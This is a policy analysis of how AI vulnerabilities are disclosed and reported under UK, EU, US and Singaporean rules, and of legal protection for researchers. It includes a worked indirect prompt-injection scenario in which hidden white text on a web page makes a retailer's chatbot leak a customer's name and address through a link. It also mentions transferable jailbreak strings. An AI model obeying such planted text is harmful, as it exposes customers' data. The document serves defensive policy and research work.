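| Developers provide patches where possible and notify operators, who deliver them to End-users | 11.1 | 5.4.1-1 | None | Not specified |
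| Developers have contingency plans, particularly for when they cannot provide an update | 11.1.1 | 5.4.1-1.1 | None | Not applicable |
| Operators proactively tell End-users about security updates | 10.2.2 | 5.3.1-2.2 | None | Any "accessible way" |

The warning under 3.2 is meant to help operators "threat model their systems", which means working out how an attacker could use the flaw against them. The UK government recommends, but does not require, that the warning describe the risks, their possible effects and what to do about them. A Developer could therefore comply by stating in one line of its documentation that prompt injection is still possible.

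The timing of notification is a bigger weakness. Developers have to warn operators about threats they cannot resolve, and tell them about patches once they are available. A Developer that spends four months retraining a model could argue that it can resolve the threat but has no patch yet, so operators might hear nothing during months when they could have switched off the affected feature.

Contingency plans should help with flaws that nobody knows how to remove. However, all four of Sotiropoulos's examples for 11.1.1 concern old software that a company cannot upgrade, such as a chatbot tied to a legacy customer database. He suggests rate limits and extra logging for that chatbot. Those measures might slow an attack on a current model but would not stop the model from following an attacker's instructions.

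In the Joint Guidelines, NCSC and CISA say that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users usually cannot see enough of the component, or lack the expertise, to judge its risks. If a provider cannot mitigate a risk, it should tell these users what risks they and their own users are accepting, and advise them on how to use the component securely.

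The Joint Guidelines treat advice on secure use as part of the provider's responsibility, whereas the UK Code only recommends it. But the UK Code covers more flaws. A provider with a filter that blocks most attacks could say it had mitigated the risk, and so would not have to tell anyone under the Joint Guidelines. It would still have to warn operators under the UK Code because it had not resolved the threat.

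### A retailer's chatbot

Sotiropoulos gives the example of a small retailer that uses another company's language model, through an API, for a chatbot that recommends products and tracks orders. Suppose the chatbot can also read web pages, such as a manufacturer's product page. A researcher discovers that white text on a page's white background can make the chatbot look up a customer's order and put the name and address into a link to an outside website. If the customer clicks the link, the website's owner gets the data. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions come from material the model reads, not from the user.

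Both companies need a published disclosure policy. The model company is a Developer. The retailer is a Developer because it created the chatbot and a System Operator because it runs the chatbot. The retailer is less obviously an operator of the underlying model, which runs on the model company's servers. But Sotiropoulos suggests that a company selling access to a model should email its API customers about patches, so he evidently counts those customers among the operators the company must notify.

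The researcher may not know whose model the chatbot uses, so he or she writes to the retailer, whose name is on it. The retailer replies within the time its policy promises and tries to reproduce the leak. It can then stop the chatbot from reading outside pages, or remove links from its answers, without waiting for anyone else. Sotiropoulos recommends giving a chatbot only the access it needs and considering what would happen if it used its connections in the wrong order. A retailer that had done this might have noticed the danger of letting the chatbot read a stranger's page and then open customers' orders.

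The retailer may consider the matter closed once it has protected its own customers, but other businesses that use the model would still be at risk, and they won't know unless the retailer tells the model company. The UK government comes closest to requiring the retailer to do so in two provisions on suppliers. Under provision 2.7, the retailer must carry out due diligence on an external provider, and under 3.3, it should get assurance that an outside company responsible for a risk can address it. A retailer asking for that assurance would probably describe the flaw, but it could also accept a general statement about the supplier's security.

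The retailer can report the flaw under the model company's disclosure policy. It has a reason to do so if it needs the company to fix the model, but less reason if its own workaround is good enough.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure arrangements of 264 AI vendors. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they concluded that companies building on other firms' models should either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to those services' policies. The retailer could do both with two sentences in its policy. Naming the supplier might help an attacker choose a method, but researchers would no longer have to guess whose model the retailer uses.

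The model company may reject a forwarded report. Of the policies Piao and colleagues studied that classified prompt injection, ten included it in their scope and four excluded it. One company accepted certain flaws only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. The retailer's chatbot reveals data without changing any, so that company could reject the report under a strict reading of its policy.

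The retailer can supply details that the researcher, who sees only its chatbot, lacks, such as which version of the model it rents and what instructions it gives the model. For *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the reporting tool of that name, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts, including nine people at AI developers. The developers stressed that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, but most reporting forms cover only the model's name. The retailer should remove customers' data from its logs before sending them.

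If the model company can fix the flaw, it must notify the retailer and its other API customers. The retailer must then tell shoppers about the security update. The retailer must also tell them before it updates a model (requirement 7.4), which is awkward for an urgent fix and impossible if the model company changes the hosted model without notice. The UK government recommends that Developers offer previews and versioned APIs, which would at least give the retailer time to test the new version.

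If the model company cannot fix the flaw, it has to warn every operator, and the operators have to warn their end-users. Since anyone can shop online, warning all shoppers means announcing the flaw publicly. The government recommends "detailed descriptions of the risks", but one for this flaw would show attackers where to hide their text while other shops' chatbots were still vulnerable. The provision has no exception for withholding details until operators have protected themselves.

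The retailer could deal with this by describing the effect and leaving out the method. It might tell shoppers that the chatbot has stopped reading outside pages because of a security problem. In a similar example from Sotiropoulos, a company tells staff that it has disabled a chatbot's email function after a prompt injection attack.

Some customers may not be warned. If the chatbot can look up anyone's order, it could reveal the address of a customer who ordered by phone and has never used the chatbot. That customer isn't an End-user, so neither 3.2 nor 10.2.2 requires the retailer to tell them. They may count as an "Affected Entity", a category that can include people who have never interacted with the system. Companies should support Affected Entities during and after an incident. Data protection law may require the retailer to do more.

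### The same flaw in an open-weight model

Now suppose the model has open weights, which anyone can download. The retailer runs a copy on its own servers, and there are thousands of other copies.

The retailer still needs a disclosure policy and can still tell shoppers about security updates, because these duties depend only on the retailer. It has more control than it had through the API, because the model changes only when the retailer changes it. But it also has more work, because it has to install any corrected weights the developer releases, evaluate the new model and repeat any training it added to the old one.

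The developer's duties work less well for open models, because the developer cannot replace copies that other people have downloaded and may not know who has them. Sotiropoulos suggests announcing security updates in release notes, on mailing lists and on community forums, and setting up automatic updates for the weights. This is sensible, but an operator that doesn't follow the forum or use the automatic updates will not hear about the update. The developer would still have followed his guide, which treats a forum announcement as a way to notify System Operators.

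A gap also arises when another company comes between the developer and the retailer. Suppose a small firm trains the model further on shopping conversations and publishes its own version, which the retailer downloads. The firm is a Developer, but it is not a System Operator unless it also deploys the model. The original developer has to warn System Operators and notify them of patches, but it has no such duty to other Developers. The firm may therefore never learn of the flaw, even though it is the company the retailer is most likely to ask.

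A separate UK government requirement, 8.1.2, could help operators work out whether they have a vulnerable copy. Developers must release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file, for model components they make available to others. If an advisory listed the hashes of the flawed versions, the retailer could compare them with the hash of its own file. However, further training changes the file and therefore its hash, so the small firm's version would not match even if it still had the flaw.

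There is good evidence that flawed copies stay in use after a public warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of the models (22.1 per cent) in more than 5,000 projects. The flagged models also appeared in over 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face and had 419 versions that had been trained further. One, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects.

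Many of these flaws were in the model files, such as code that runs when a program loads the model, and none were prompt injections. Scanners can find flaws in files more easily than a weakness in how a model responds to text. A mention of a model in public code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the program, or that its author chose the model after the warning. But the search could not cover private code, so the real number of users may be much higher.

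Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how projects used the flagged models. None of the patterns included code that checked where the model came from or made it safe before loading it. In 2023, NCSC and CISA had advised providers to scan imported models and run them in isolation, as they would untrusted code. The operator's precautions matter more for an open model than for a rented one, because the developer can't reliably reach everyone who has a copy.

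### Sellers, open-source projects and researchers

A model hub or marketplace could help warn users, since it may know which accounts downloaded a model. But the UK government considers companies that only offer or sell models unlikely to be in scope of the AI Code, so the Code probably doesn't require a marketplace to forward a warning to its customers. A cloud company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access, however, is probably a System Operator, because it deploys the model.

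The government directs companies that only sell models to its codes on software and cyber governance. The software code covers notifying customers about vulnerabilities, which could fill the gap for a paid marketplace, but it is less clear whether someone who downloads a free model is a customer. ETSI left out the passage on sellers. These companies fit neither its definition of Developer nor its definition of System Operator, so the result is much the same, except that ETSI does not direct them to another code.

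Both texts also include the caveat that some provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models. Neither lists those provisions, but both refer readers to the implementation guide, where Sotiropoulos gives open-model examples for all four duties in the chain. The caveat is therefore better read as allowing the developer of an open model to post a public notice when it has no list of customers to email than as excusing it from warning anyone.

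The UK government limits the exemption for academic research to systems "which are not going to be deployed". A university team that keeps its model in the laboratory has no duties under the Code. If the team publishes the weights and the retailer builds a chatbot on them, the team may say that it never intended anyone to deploy the model, but the retailer has deployed it.

The retailer cannot rely on that exemption for itself. If the model is poorly documented or poorly secured, the retailer has to justify its choice in writing, assess the risks, put mitigating controls in place and share the justification with End-users. The retailer would be wise to check first whether the team plans to fix flaws at all. The government could settle whether the team is exempt by stating that publishing weights for general use ends the exemption.

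### Telling several companies at once

The hidden text that fools the retailer's chatbot may also work on models from other companies. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that character strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on several commercial chatbots. Longpre and colleagues cite this research as evidence of "universal flaws". Warning one company about such a flaw protects only part of the public. The warnings the UK government requires go to a developer's own operators, not to its competitors.

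At present, whoever finds a flaw usually has to contact each company separately. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and others reported to providers that a single invisible character could disrupt various commercial language systems. The providers gave little response, and most did not fix the flaw at the time.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default. The reporting forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for MITRE ATLAS. A researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models might have to describe it five times, under different rules about what they can publish.

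Their tool, FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form, with six required fields, and send the report to several developers and coordinators. The report is in a standard format that computers can read, and researchers who prefer to contact companies themselves can download it. In the retailer's case, the researcher could report to the model company and its competitors on the same day, without relying on the retailer to forward the report. The researcher would still have to know or guess which models were vulnerable, and the tool cannot make a developer respond.

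*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would route reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its open models. If operators could subscribe as well, the retailer would hear about flaws in the model it uses even if the developer had never heard of the retailer. This would be most useful for open-weight models. But attackers would want to subscribe too, so the centre would have to vet subscribers, or send operators only the protective steps until most had had time to act.

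## When must a developer tell the authorities?

None of the national AI guidelines requires a developer to report a vulnerability to a government body, but laws sometimes do. The most important for AI products is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report a vulnerability within 24 hours if attackers are already using it.

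### The nearest wording in each text

NCSC and CISA come closest to involving governments. They ask providers to work with industry, academia and governments "to share best practice as appropriate", which a company can do without mentioning a flaw. They also tell providers to treat security risks as critical where a compromise could cause physical damage, leak confidential information or have legal implications. Even for those risks, they don't suggest contacting a national agency.

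Every notice in the UK Code goes to another business or to the people who use the system. The UK government also recommends that contracts with End-users set out how they will get help after an incident. ETSI copied these provisions without adding an authority to the recipients, but it notes that organisations may have responsibilities under other regulations and that Developers can be providers under the EU's AI Act.

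The advice on incident plans in Sotiropoulos's guide to the UK Code doesn't include telling an agency, though his references for those plans include a checklist from Singapore's SingCERT. In one of his recovery scenarios, it is the authorities who notify a chatbot's makers that somebody has been using it for misinformation campaigns for six months. He also suggests that the developers of an open model consider watermark verification, to help authorities and customers deal with advanced attacks.

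The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore made its 2024 AI documents optional, so they cannot create a reporting duty. Rahmat Lim's *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the addendum on AI agents as intended to support system owners. The closest thing to a reporting duty is still the feedback process for users, which sends reports to the system owner and not to the agency.

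Data protection law is stricter than any of these texts. If attackers use a flaw to obtain personal data, a company in the UK normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In Singapore, a company has three calendar days to report a breach after concluding that it is serious enough to notify. Both duties apply only when there has been a breach, so if a researcher uses two test accounts to show that a chatbot could leak customers' orders, the researcher has found a vulnerability but the company may have no breach to report.

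### Voluntary routes

Developers and finders can still contact an agency if they want to.

| Route | What it accepts | When it steps in | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC vulnerability reporting service | Flaws in UK government online services | When the finder cannot reach the service's owner or gets no response | No |
| CISA coordinated vulnerability disclosure programme | New flaws in products and services, including industrial equipment, medical devices and ordinary IT | When someone reports a flaw that needs coordination with a supplier | Not as a separate category |
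| SingCERT | Suspected flaws in products and services | When a finder wants help contacting the owner | No |

The NCSC's service is the narrowest. It could accept a report about a government department's chatbot, but not one about a retailer's. Someone who finds a flaw in a private British company's AI product and gets no reply from the company has no obvious public route for reporting it in the UK, even though the NCSC led the work on the Joint Guidelines.

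CISA's programme is much broader and covers AI software as ordinary IT. CISA works with the supplier on a fix and a public notice. If the supplier doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after its first attempt to contact them, whether or not a fix exists. A developer that needs four months to retrain a model should therefore reply early and propose dates.

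The CERT Coordination Center is a better choice for some AI flaws. Its parent, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, so a report is more likely to reach someone who knows how models fail. The Center is a government-funded research organisation rather than an agency, so reporting a flaw to it does not count as telling the US government.

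Coordinators can also help a developer that wants to warn its competitors but is reluctant to send them a working attack or doesn't know whom to contact.

### CISA's playbook for AI companies

CISA's fullest advice on sharing information about AI with the government is the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the part of CISA that works with private companies to plan for and respond to attacks. In 2024, the collaborative held two exercises in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system. Sotiropoulos lists the first exercise among his references for recovery plans.

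The playbook covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents, and sharing is voluntary. It has one checklist for information that could be useful at any time, such as suspicious activity or new ways of attacking AI systems, and another for a particular incident or vulnerability. The second checklist lists details to share, such as how the company discovered the problem, which AI systems have it and what the company has done in response. A developer could also use this checklist as a template for its own internal records.

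Companies can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees the information they send. Its labels run from TLP:RED, for named recipients only, to TLP:CLEAR, for anyone. CISA can then warn other companies or publish an advisory within those limits.

The legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. A company that shares information as the Act sets out is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, though customers can still sue over the flaw itself. The company keeps any trade secret protection and legal privilege, and the information is exempt from freedom of information requests. The Act also limits how regulators can use the information against the company.

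The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. A prompt injection that exposes private files should qualify. A jailbreak that only produces dangerous instructions is less certain to qualify, because the Act defines security controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, so a chatbot maker has to review any logged conversations it attaches.

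The playbook remains voluntary, but its legal basis has become less dependable. Congress let the 2015 Act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and then extended it only to 30 September 2026. Before a company shares a flaw, its lawyers now have to check whether the Act is in force. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a separate centre for sharing information about threats to AI, led by CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security.

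### What the EU requires

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They report through a single online platform to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Stage | Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Notice of the exploited vulnerability and, where applicable, the member states where the product is available |
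| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the product, the flaw and the attack, with any measures taken and steps users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Severity and impact, details of the fix, and any information about the attacker |

"Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's report starts the 24-hour deadline only if it contains such evidence. Severe incidents that affect a product's security have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

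The deadline for the final report depends on when a remedy exists, so it can allow time for retraining. But a mitigation also counts as a remedy. If a developer blocks the known attack with a filter after three days, the final report is due 14 days later, possibly months before the corrected model is ready.

The duties on disclosure policies start later, on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and provide a contact address for reports. They must let users contact them by means other than automated tools, so a chatbot or web form alone is not enough. They must also publish information about flaws they have fixed, but in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

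From that date, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share the relevant code or documentation if it has written a fix. The UK Code has no such requirement, so a business that works around a flaw in its supplier's model can keep the discovery to itself.

Until December 2027, a company may have to tell the authorities about an exploited flaw within a day, even though the Act does not yet require it to give outsiders an address for reporting flaws. The duty to tell the authorities also covers products already on the market.

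### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It covers companies anywhere in the world that make them available in the EU. An AI coding tool that customers install clearly qualifies, as does a smart speaker with a voice assistant.

The Act generally does not cover a model offered only as an online service. It covers remote processing only when the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and the product needs it for one of its functions. If a model company offers a phone app, the app is a product, and the servers running the model are probably part of it. If people reach the same model only through a website, there is no product to regulate. Oddly, a company with an app could therefore have to report a flaw in its model, while a competitor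 with an identical flaw and no app would not.

The Act would not cover the retailer's shopping chatbot on a website, but could cover it as part of the retailer's app. The retailer did not design the model it rents, so it could argue that a flaw in the model isn't in its product. However, relying on that argument would be unwise if attackers were using the app to steal addresses.

Online services still have some reporting duties. The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents, and the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious ones. Both duties concern harm or disruption, so neither requires a company to report a dangerous flaw that nobody has used.

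The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a hobbyist who gives away an open-weight model with no commercial purpose. It may cover a company that releases one as part of its business. However, the Act defines software in terms of computer code, and although the program that loads a model's weights is certainly code, it is debatable whether the weights file is.

It is also unclear whether developers must report jailbreaks. Under the Act, a vulnerability is a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines that term broadly enough to include harm to people as well as systems. But users who jailbreak a chatbot through their own accounts may not be attacking a system without its owner's permission in the Act's sense. If every jailbreak posted online counted, a large developer might have to send early warnings every day.

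The reporting duty is less than three months old, too new to judge whether it works for AI. Even a developer that has sent all three reports will know little about what the authorities learned from them. ENISA must prepare a technical report on emerging trends every two years for the NIS Cooperation Group, a body of EU and national officials, but the first is not due until September 2028.

### The argument over mandatory notice

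EU legislators justified the duty mainly by the need to warn others. Most products are sold throughout the EU, so a flaw exploited in one country threatens the rest. The national team that receives a report must therefore pass it to its counterparts where the product is available. The legislators also wanted national teams and ENISA to have an overview of exploited flaws, which individual companies cannot provide.

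Both reasons apply strongly to AI, because one attack may work on several companies' models. An agency that received similar reports from a bank, a shop and a model company could recognise the underlying flaw sooner than any of them. But under the Act, reports go to agencies rather than competitors, so other developers benefit only if the agencies warn them promptly and in enough detail to respond.

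Opponents worry most about collecting details of unpatched vulnerabilities in one place. In October 2023, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Trend Micro and the Citizen Lab signed an open letter against the reporting rules in the draft Act. They argued that a government database of these vulnerabilities would attract attackers, that governments could use it for surveillance or intelligence, and that early reporting could interfere with researchers and suppliers working on a fix.

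ETSI was just as critical in its 2024 survey of vulnerability disclosure. It said regulators issue "mandates that are impossible to implement" and called recent laws on public disclosure "themselves significant vulnerabilities". It warned that a leak is dangerous even within a fairly closed group, because criminals typically work out how to exploit a significant flaw in less than an hour. It also put the average price of an unknown flaw at $10,000 to $100,000, which gives people with access to a government database a reason to steal from it.

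A developer that reports an unfixed flaw to a national cyber agency might reasonably worry that some people there would rather leave it unfixed for intelligence use. According to ETSI, almost every country with an established national security agency has a process for deciding whether to disclose an unknown flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or law enforcement. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that runs the UK's process, and the NSA was a partner in the Joint Guidelines.

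China provides the clearest example of a broader duty. Since September 2021, suppliers of network products have had two days to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the Log4j flaw, which Alibaba Cloud's Chen Zhaojun had reported to Apache. Companies that sell in both China and the EU may now have to report the same flaw to both governments, and ETSI notes that neither set of rules deals with conflicts with the other.

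The final EU text addresses some of the criticism. It covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so secrecy protects users less than it would for an unknown flaw. Manufacturers can say how sensitive the information is, and the national team can, for security reasons, delay passing it on. Still, a flaw in a model may stay unfixed for much longer than a software bug, and other attackers may not know about it yet, so agencies would do better to store a description of the effect and the affected versions than a prompt that triggers the flaw.

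The other main objection is that reporting burdens small developers. According to ETSI, the resources needed to understand disclosure and repair flaws are a significant barrier for small firms. In a team of three, the person writing the 24-hour warning may also be the only one who can take the model offline. The EU partly allows for this by exempting micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still send the warning. Larger companies that break the reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

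On balance, there is a good case for requiring developers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already using, but a weak one when only the finder and the developer know about the flaw. The UK government could use its Code to recommend, rather than require, notice of actively exploited flaws, including those in online services that the EU's product rules don't cover. It would also need to give developers somewhere to send the notice, since the NCSC's reporting service is only for flaws in government systems.

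## Are researchers who report flaws protected from legal action?

Researchers who report a flaw to a company or agency may be admitting to a crime, because finding the flaw can involve using a computer system without permission. The national AI guidelines give them little protection. Only the Joint Guidelines recommend that companies permit testing, and none of the documents recommends that they promise not to sue. Researchers' protection therefore depends on the wording of each company's policy and on criminal law, which in the UK and Singapore has no specific defence for security research.

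### How testing can break the law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 protects computer material against unauthorised access and modification. A person's access is unauthorised if they have neither the right to control access nor consent from someone who has that right. Knowingly trying to gain such access is an offence even if the person has good motives, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

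Ordinary use of a public chatbot is lawful because the company invites people to type into it. A researcher takes a legal risk by using a prompt to reach something the company meant to keep private, such as another customer's order. Having an account probably doesn't give the researcher permission to read other people's records. A prompt that only makes the chatbot write something offensive is much less likely to be a crime.

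Either test could still break the company's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The company could sue, but it is far more likely to close the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban matters more for a hosted model than for installed software, because the researcher has no copy to keep testing and cannot check whether the company's fix works.

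### What the guidelines say about permission

NCSC and CISA ask providers to consent to security researchers looking for and reporting vulnerabilities, but leave the form of that consent to the provider. The UK government and ETSI require a published disclosure policy but do not require it to authorise any testing. A company could meet that requirement by publishing an address for reports while forbidding researchers from doing any testing.

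The UK Code recommends using independent security testers, but a company that hires testers gives them permission in the contract. The Code also recommends telling End-users which uses of a system are prohibited. If a company's list of prohibited uses included probing for weaknesses, the company would be inviting outside researchers to report flaws while banning the tests they use to find them.

Singapore's agencies are clearer but offer no more protection. SingCERT's policy gives no permission to test other organisations' systems. IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator, also passes on vulnerability reports, and its *Cyber Security Vulnerability Reporting Guide* states that IMDA will not provide "any protection or immunity from civil or criminal liability".

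### What permission can and cannot do

Permission helps protect researchers because the basic offence is accessing a system without it. If a bank's policy lets anyone test its chatbot with accounts they have created themselves, a researcher who does so has the bank's consent, and the access is authorised. The bank would also find it hard to sue the researcher for testing that its own policy invited.

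But a company can give permission only for systems it controls. A retailer that rents a language model can authorise tests of its chatbot and its order database, but the prompts run on the model company's servers, under that company's terms. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* tells US federal agencies to check that a supplier allows testing before they include its service in their policy, and to leave the service out if they cannot get the supplier's authorisation. The retailer should do the same. Otherwise, it may invite researchers to break its supplier's rules, and may lose its own access to the model as a result.

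A company's permission doesn't bind prosecutors either, though they would usually have little to prosecute if the company declined to complain and confirmed that it gave consent. The company also can't waive the legal claims of customers whose data a researcher has seen.

Companies have their own reason to give researchers written permission. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* says that the law is unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and that clear authorisation may help a company distinguish a researcher's test from a breach.

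### Two government templates

The NCSC and CISA have each published a model policy for organisations to copy, with very different wording on legal action.

| | NCSC sample policy | CISA template |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Does not give you permission" to act inconsistently with the law | "We will consider your research to be authorized" |
| Legal action by the organisation | No promise | The agency "will not recommend or pursue legal action" |
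| Legal action by others | No promise of help | The agency will make its authorisation known |
| What the researcher must do | Comply with the policy and break no law | Make "a good faith effort to comply" |

The NCSC's wording is circular. Researchers must not break the law, but whether a test breaks the law depends on whether the organisation has consented to it, and the sample policy never says that it has. The policy forbids accessing "unnecessary, excessive or significant amounts of data", which suggests that researchers will access some. A defence lawyer could argue that this implies consent, but few researchers would want to rely on that argument in court.

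CISA's wording also protects people who make honest mistakes, because it asks for a good faith effort, not perfect compliance. CISA urges agencies to leave this part of the template unchanged. Whatever wording they use, most federal executive agencies must commit to taking no legal action over research they conclude was a good faith effort to follow the policy, as Infosecurity Magazine reported when CISA issued the directive behind the template.

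CISA's template would still need some changes for AI. It allows researchers to use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm that a vulnerability exists, and they must then stop. One successful attempt may be enough to confirm a flaw in a website, but a researcher may need hundreds of attempts to show that a leak from a model is real, and each success could expose more personal data. An AI company should say how many attempts it allows and offer test accounts filled with invented data.

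The difference between the templates matters in the UK because Sotiropoulos's guide to the AI Code points chatbot makers to the NCSC toolkit. Government departments also differ in their approaches. The Record's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting mechanism leaves researchers open to prosecution* describes a Home Office policy that, like the NCSC's sample, forbids researchers from breaking any applicable law. The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants to reform the Computer Misuse Act, contrasted this policy with the Ministry of Defence's assurance that good-faith researchers won't face prosecution.

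The NCSC has since co-signed better advice in CISA's general disclosure guide of July 2026. A British AI company could take its legal paragraph from that guide's sample safe harbour and use the toolkit for everything else.

### The UK's planned defence

In December 2025 the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards". The government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Computer Misuse Act through a National Security Bill. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans described a very narrow defence:

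- It would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming it.
- They would have to carry out the tests themselves.
- Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, currently about 300 people.

This would barely help AI research. Scanning checks systems from outside for known weaknesses, whereas testing for prompt injection requires a conversation with the model. A rule against confirming a flaw would also prevent the repeated attempts needed to test a model. The Record reports that the plans do not address AI agents, which many security companies now use to search for vulnerabilities.

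The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the US have less restrictive laws and have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. That is reasonable evidence against limiting the defence to 300 people, though it doesn't settle what researchers should be allowed to do. A senior police officer told one researcher who had entered a criminal's network not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but an informal assurance like that is hard to show to an insurer.

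The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the bill as forthcoming in the summer of 2026, and by August the country had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The wait may be long, since the National Crime Agency expects another part of the reforms, cybercrime risk orders, in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). These orders would let the authorities restrict suspected hackers' activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute, so a researcher whom the police mistook for an attacker could face restrictions without being charged.

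### US and Singaporean law

American researchers have more protection, but it comes from a policy. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The research must be done solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", and must be designed to avoid harm. Its results must be used mainly to make that type of product or service, or its users, safer. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports lawyers' warnings that researchers cannot use the policy as a defence in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits.

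This definition clearly covers testing whether hidden text makes an email assistant forward private messages, but not testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants, because discrimination isn't a security flaw. Whether the policy covers jailbreaks depends on whether they count as vulnerabilities, which is unsettled.

HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the US Department of Justice to explore a policy protecting independent red teaming and "trustworthiness testing" of AI. The department began revising its advice on disclosure programmes to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. The revised advice could improve companies' policies, but it would not set rules for prosecutors on whom to charge.

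Copyright law creates a similar gap. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions for security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that the section probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that has a purpose other than security. The Copyright Office acknowledged the gap but did not create an exemption.

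Singapore's Computer Misuse Act 1993 also makes unauthorised access an offence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore mentions foreign laws in its disclosure policy, so a researcher in Singapore who tests an American company's model may need to consider the law of both countries, even if the company does not object.

### Safe harbours for AI research

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI developers make two commitments to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued by the developer, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour is more unusual, and it may be more useful for hosted models because companies close accounts far more readily than they sue.

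Longpre and colleagues listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as already having legal safe harbours for security research, but noted that Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That discretion makes the protection less reliable for researchers whose findings embarrass the company.

The safe harbour in IBM (2025) defines good-faith research almost as the Department of Justice does, but adds IBM to those whom the researcher must avoid harming. If "harm" includes bad publicity, a researcher who published an unwelcome finding might lose protection, so IBM would do better to limit the word to damage to its systems and data.

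The newest effort is HackerOne's (2026) Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026. Companies can adopt this standard statement to authorise AI testing and protect the people who do it. It supplements HackerOne's 2022 statement for ordinary security research. A shared text would save researchers from interpreting a different promise from every company, but it helps only with companies that adopt it.

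CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI invites anyone to report security flaws, but it also has a network of outside testers whom it selects through applications. It chooses which members to commission for work, and some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have clear permission, but the network does not provide it to researchers whom OpenAI turns down or who want to study something it hasn't commissioned.

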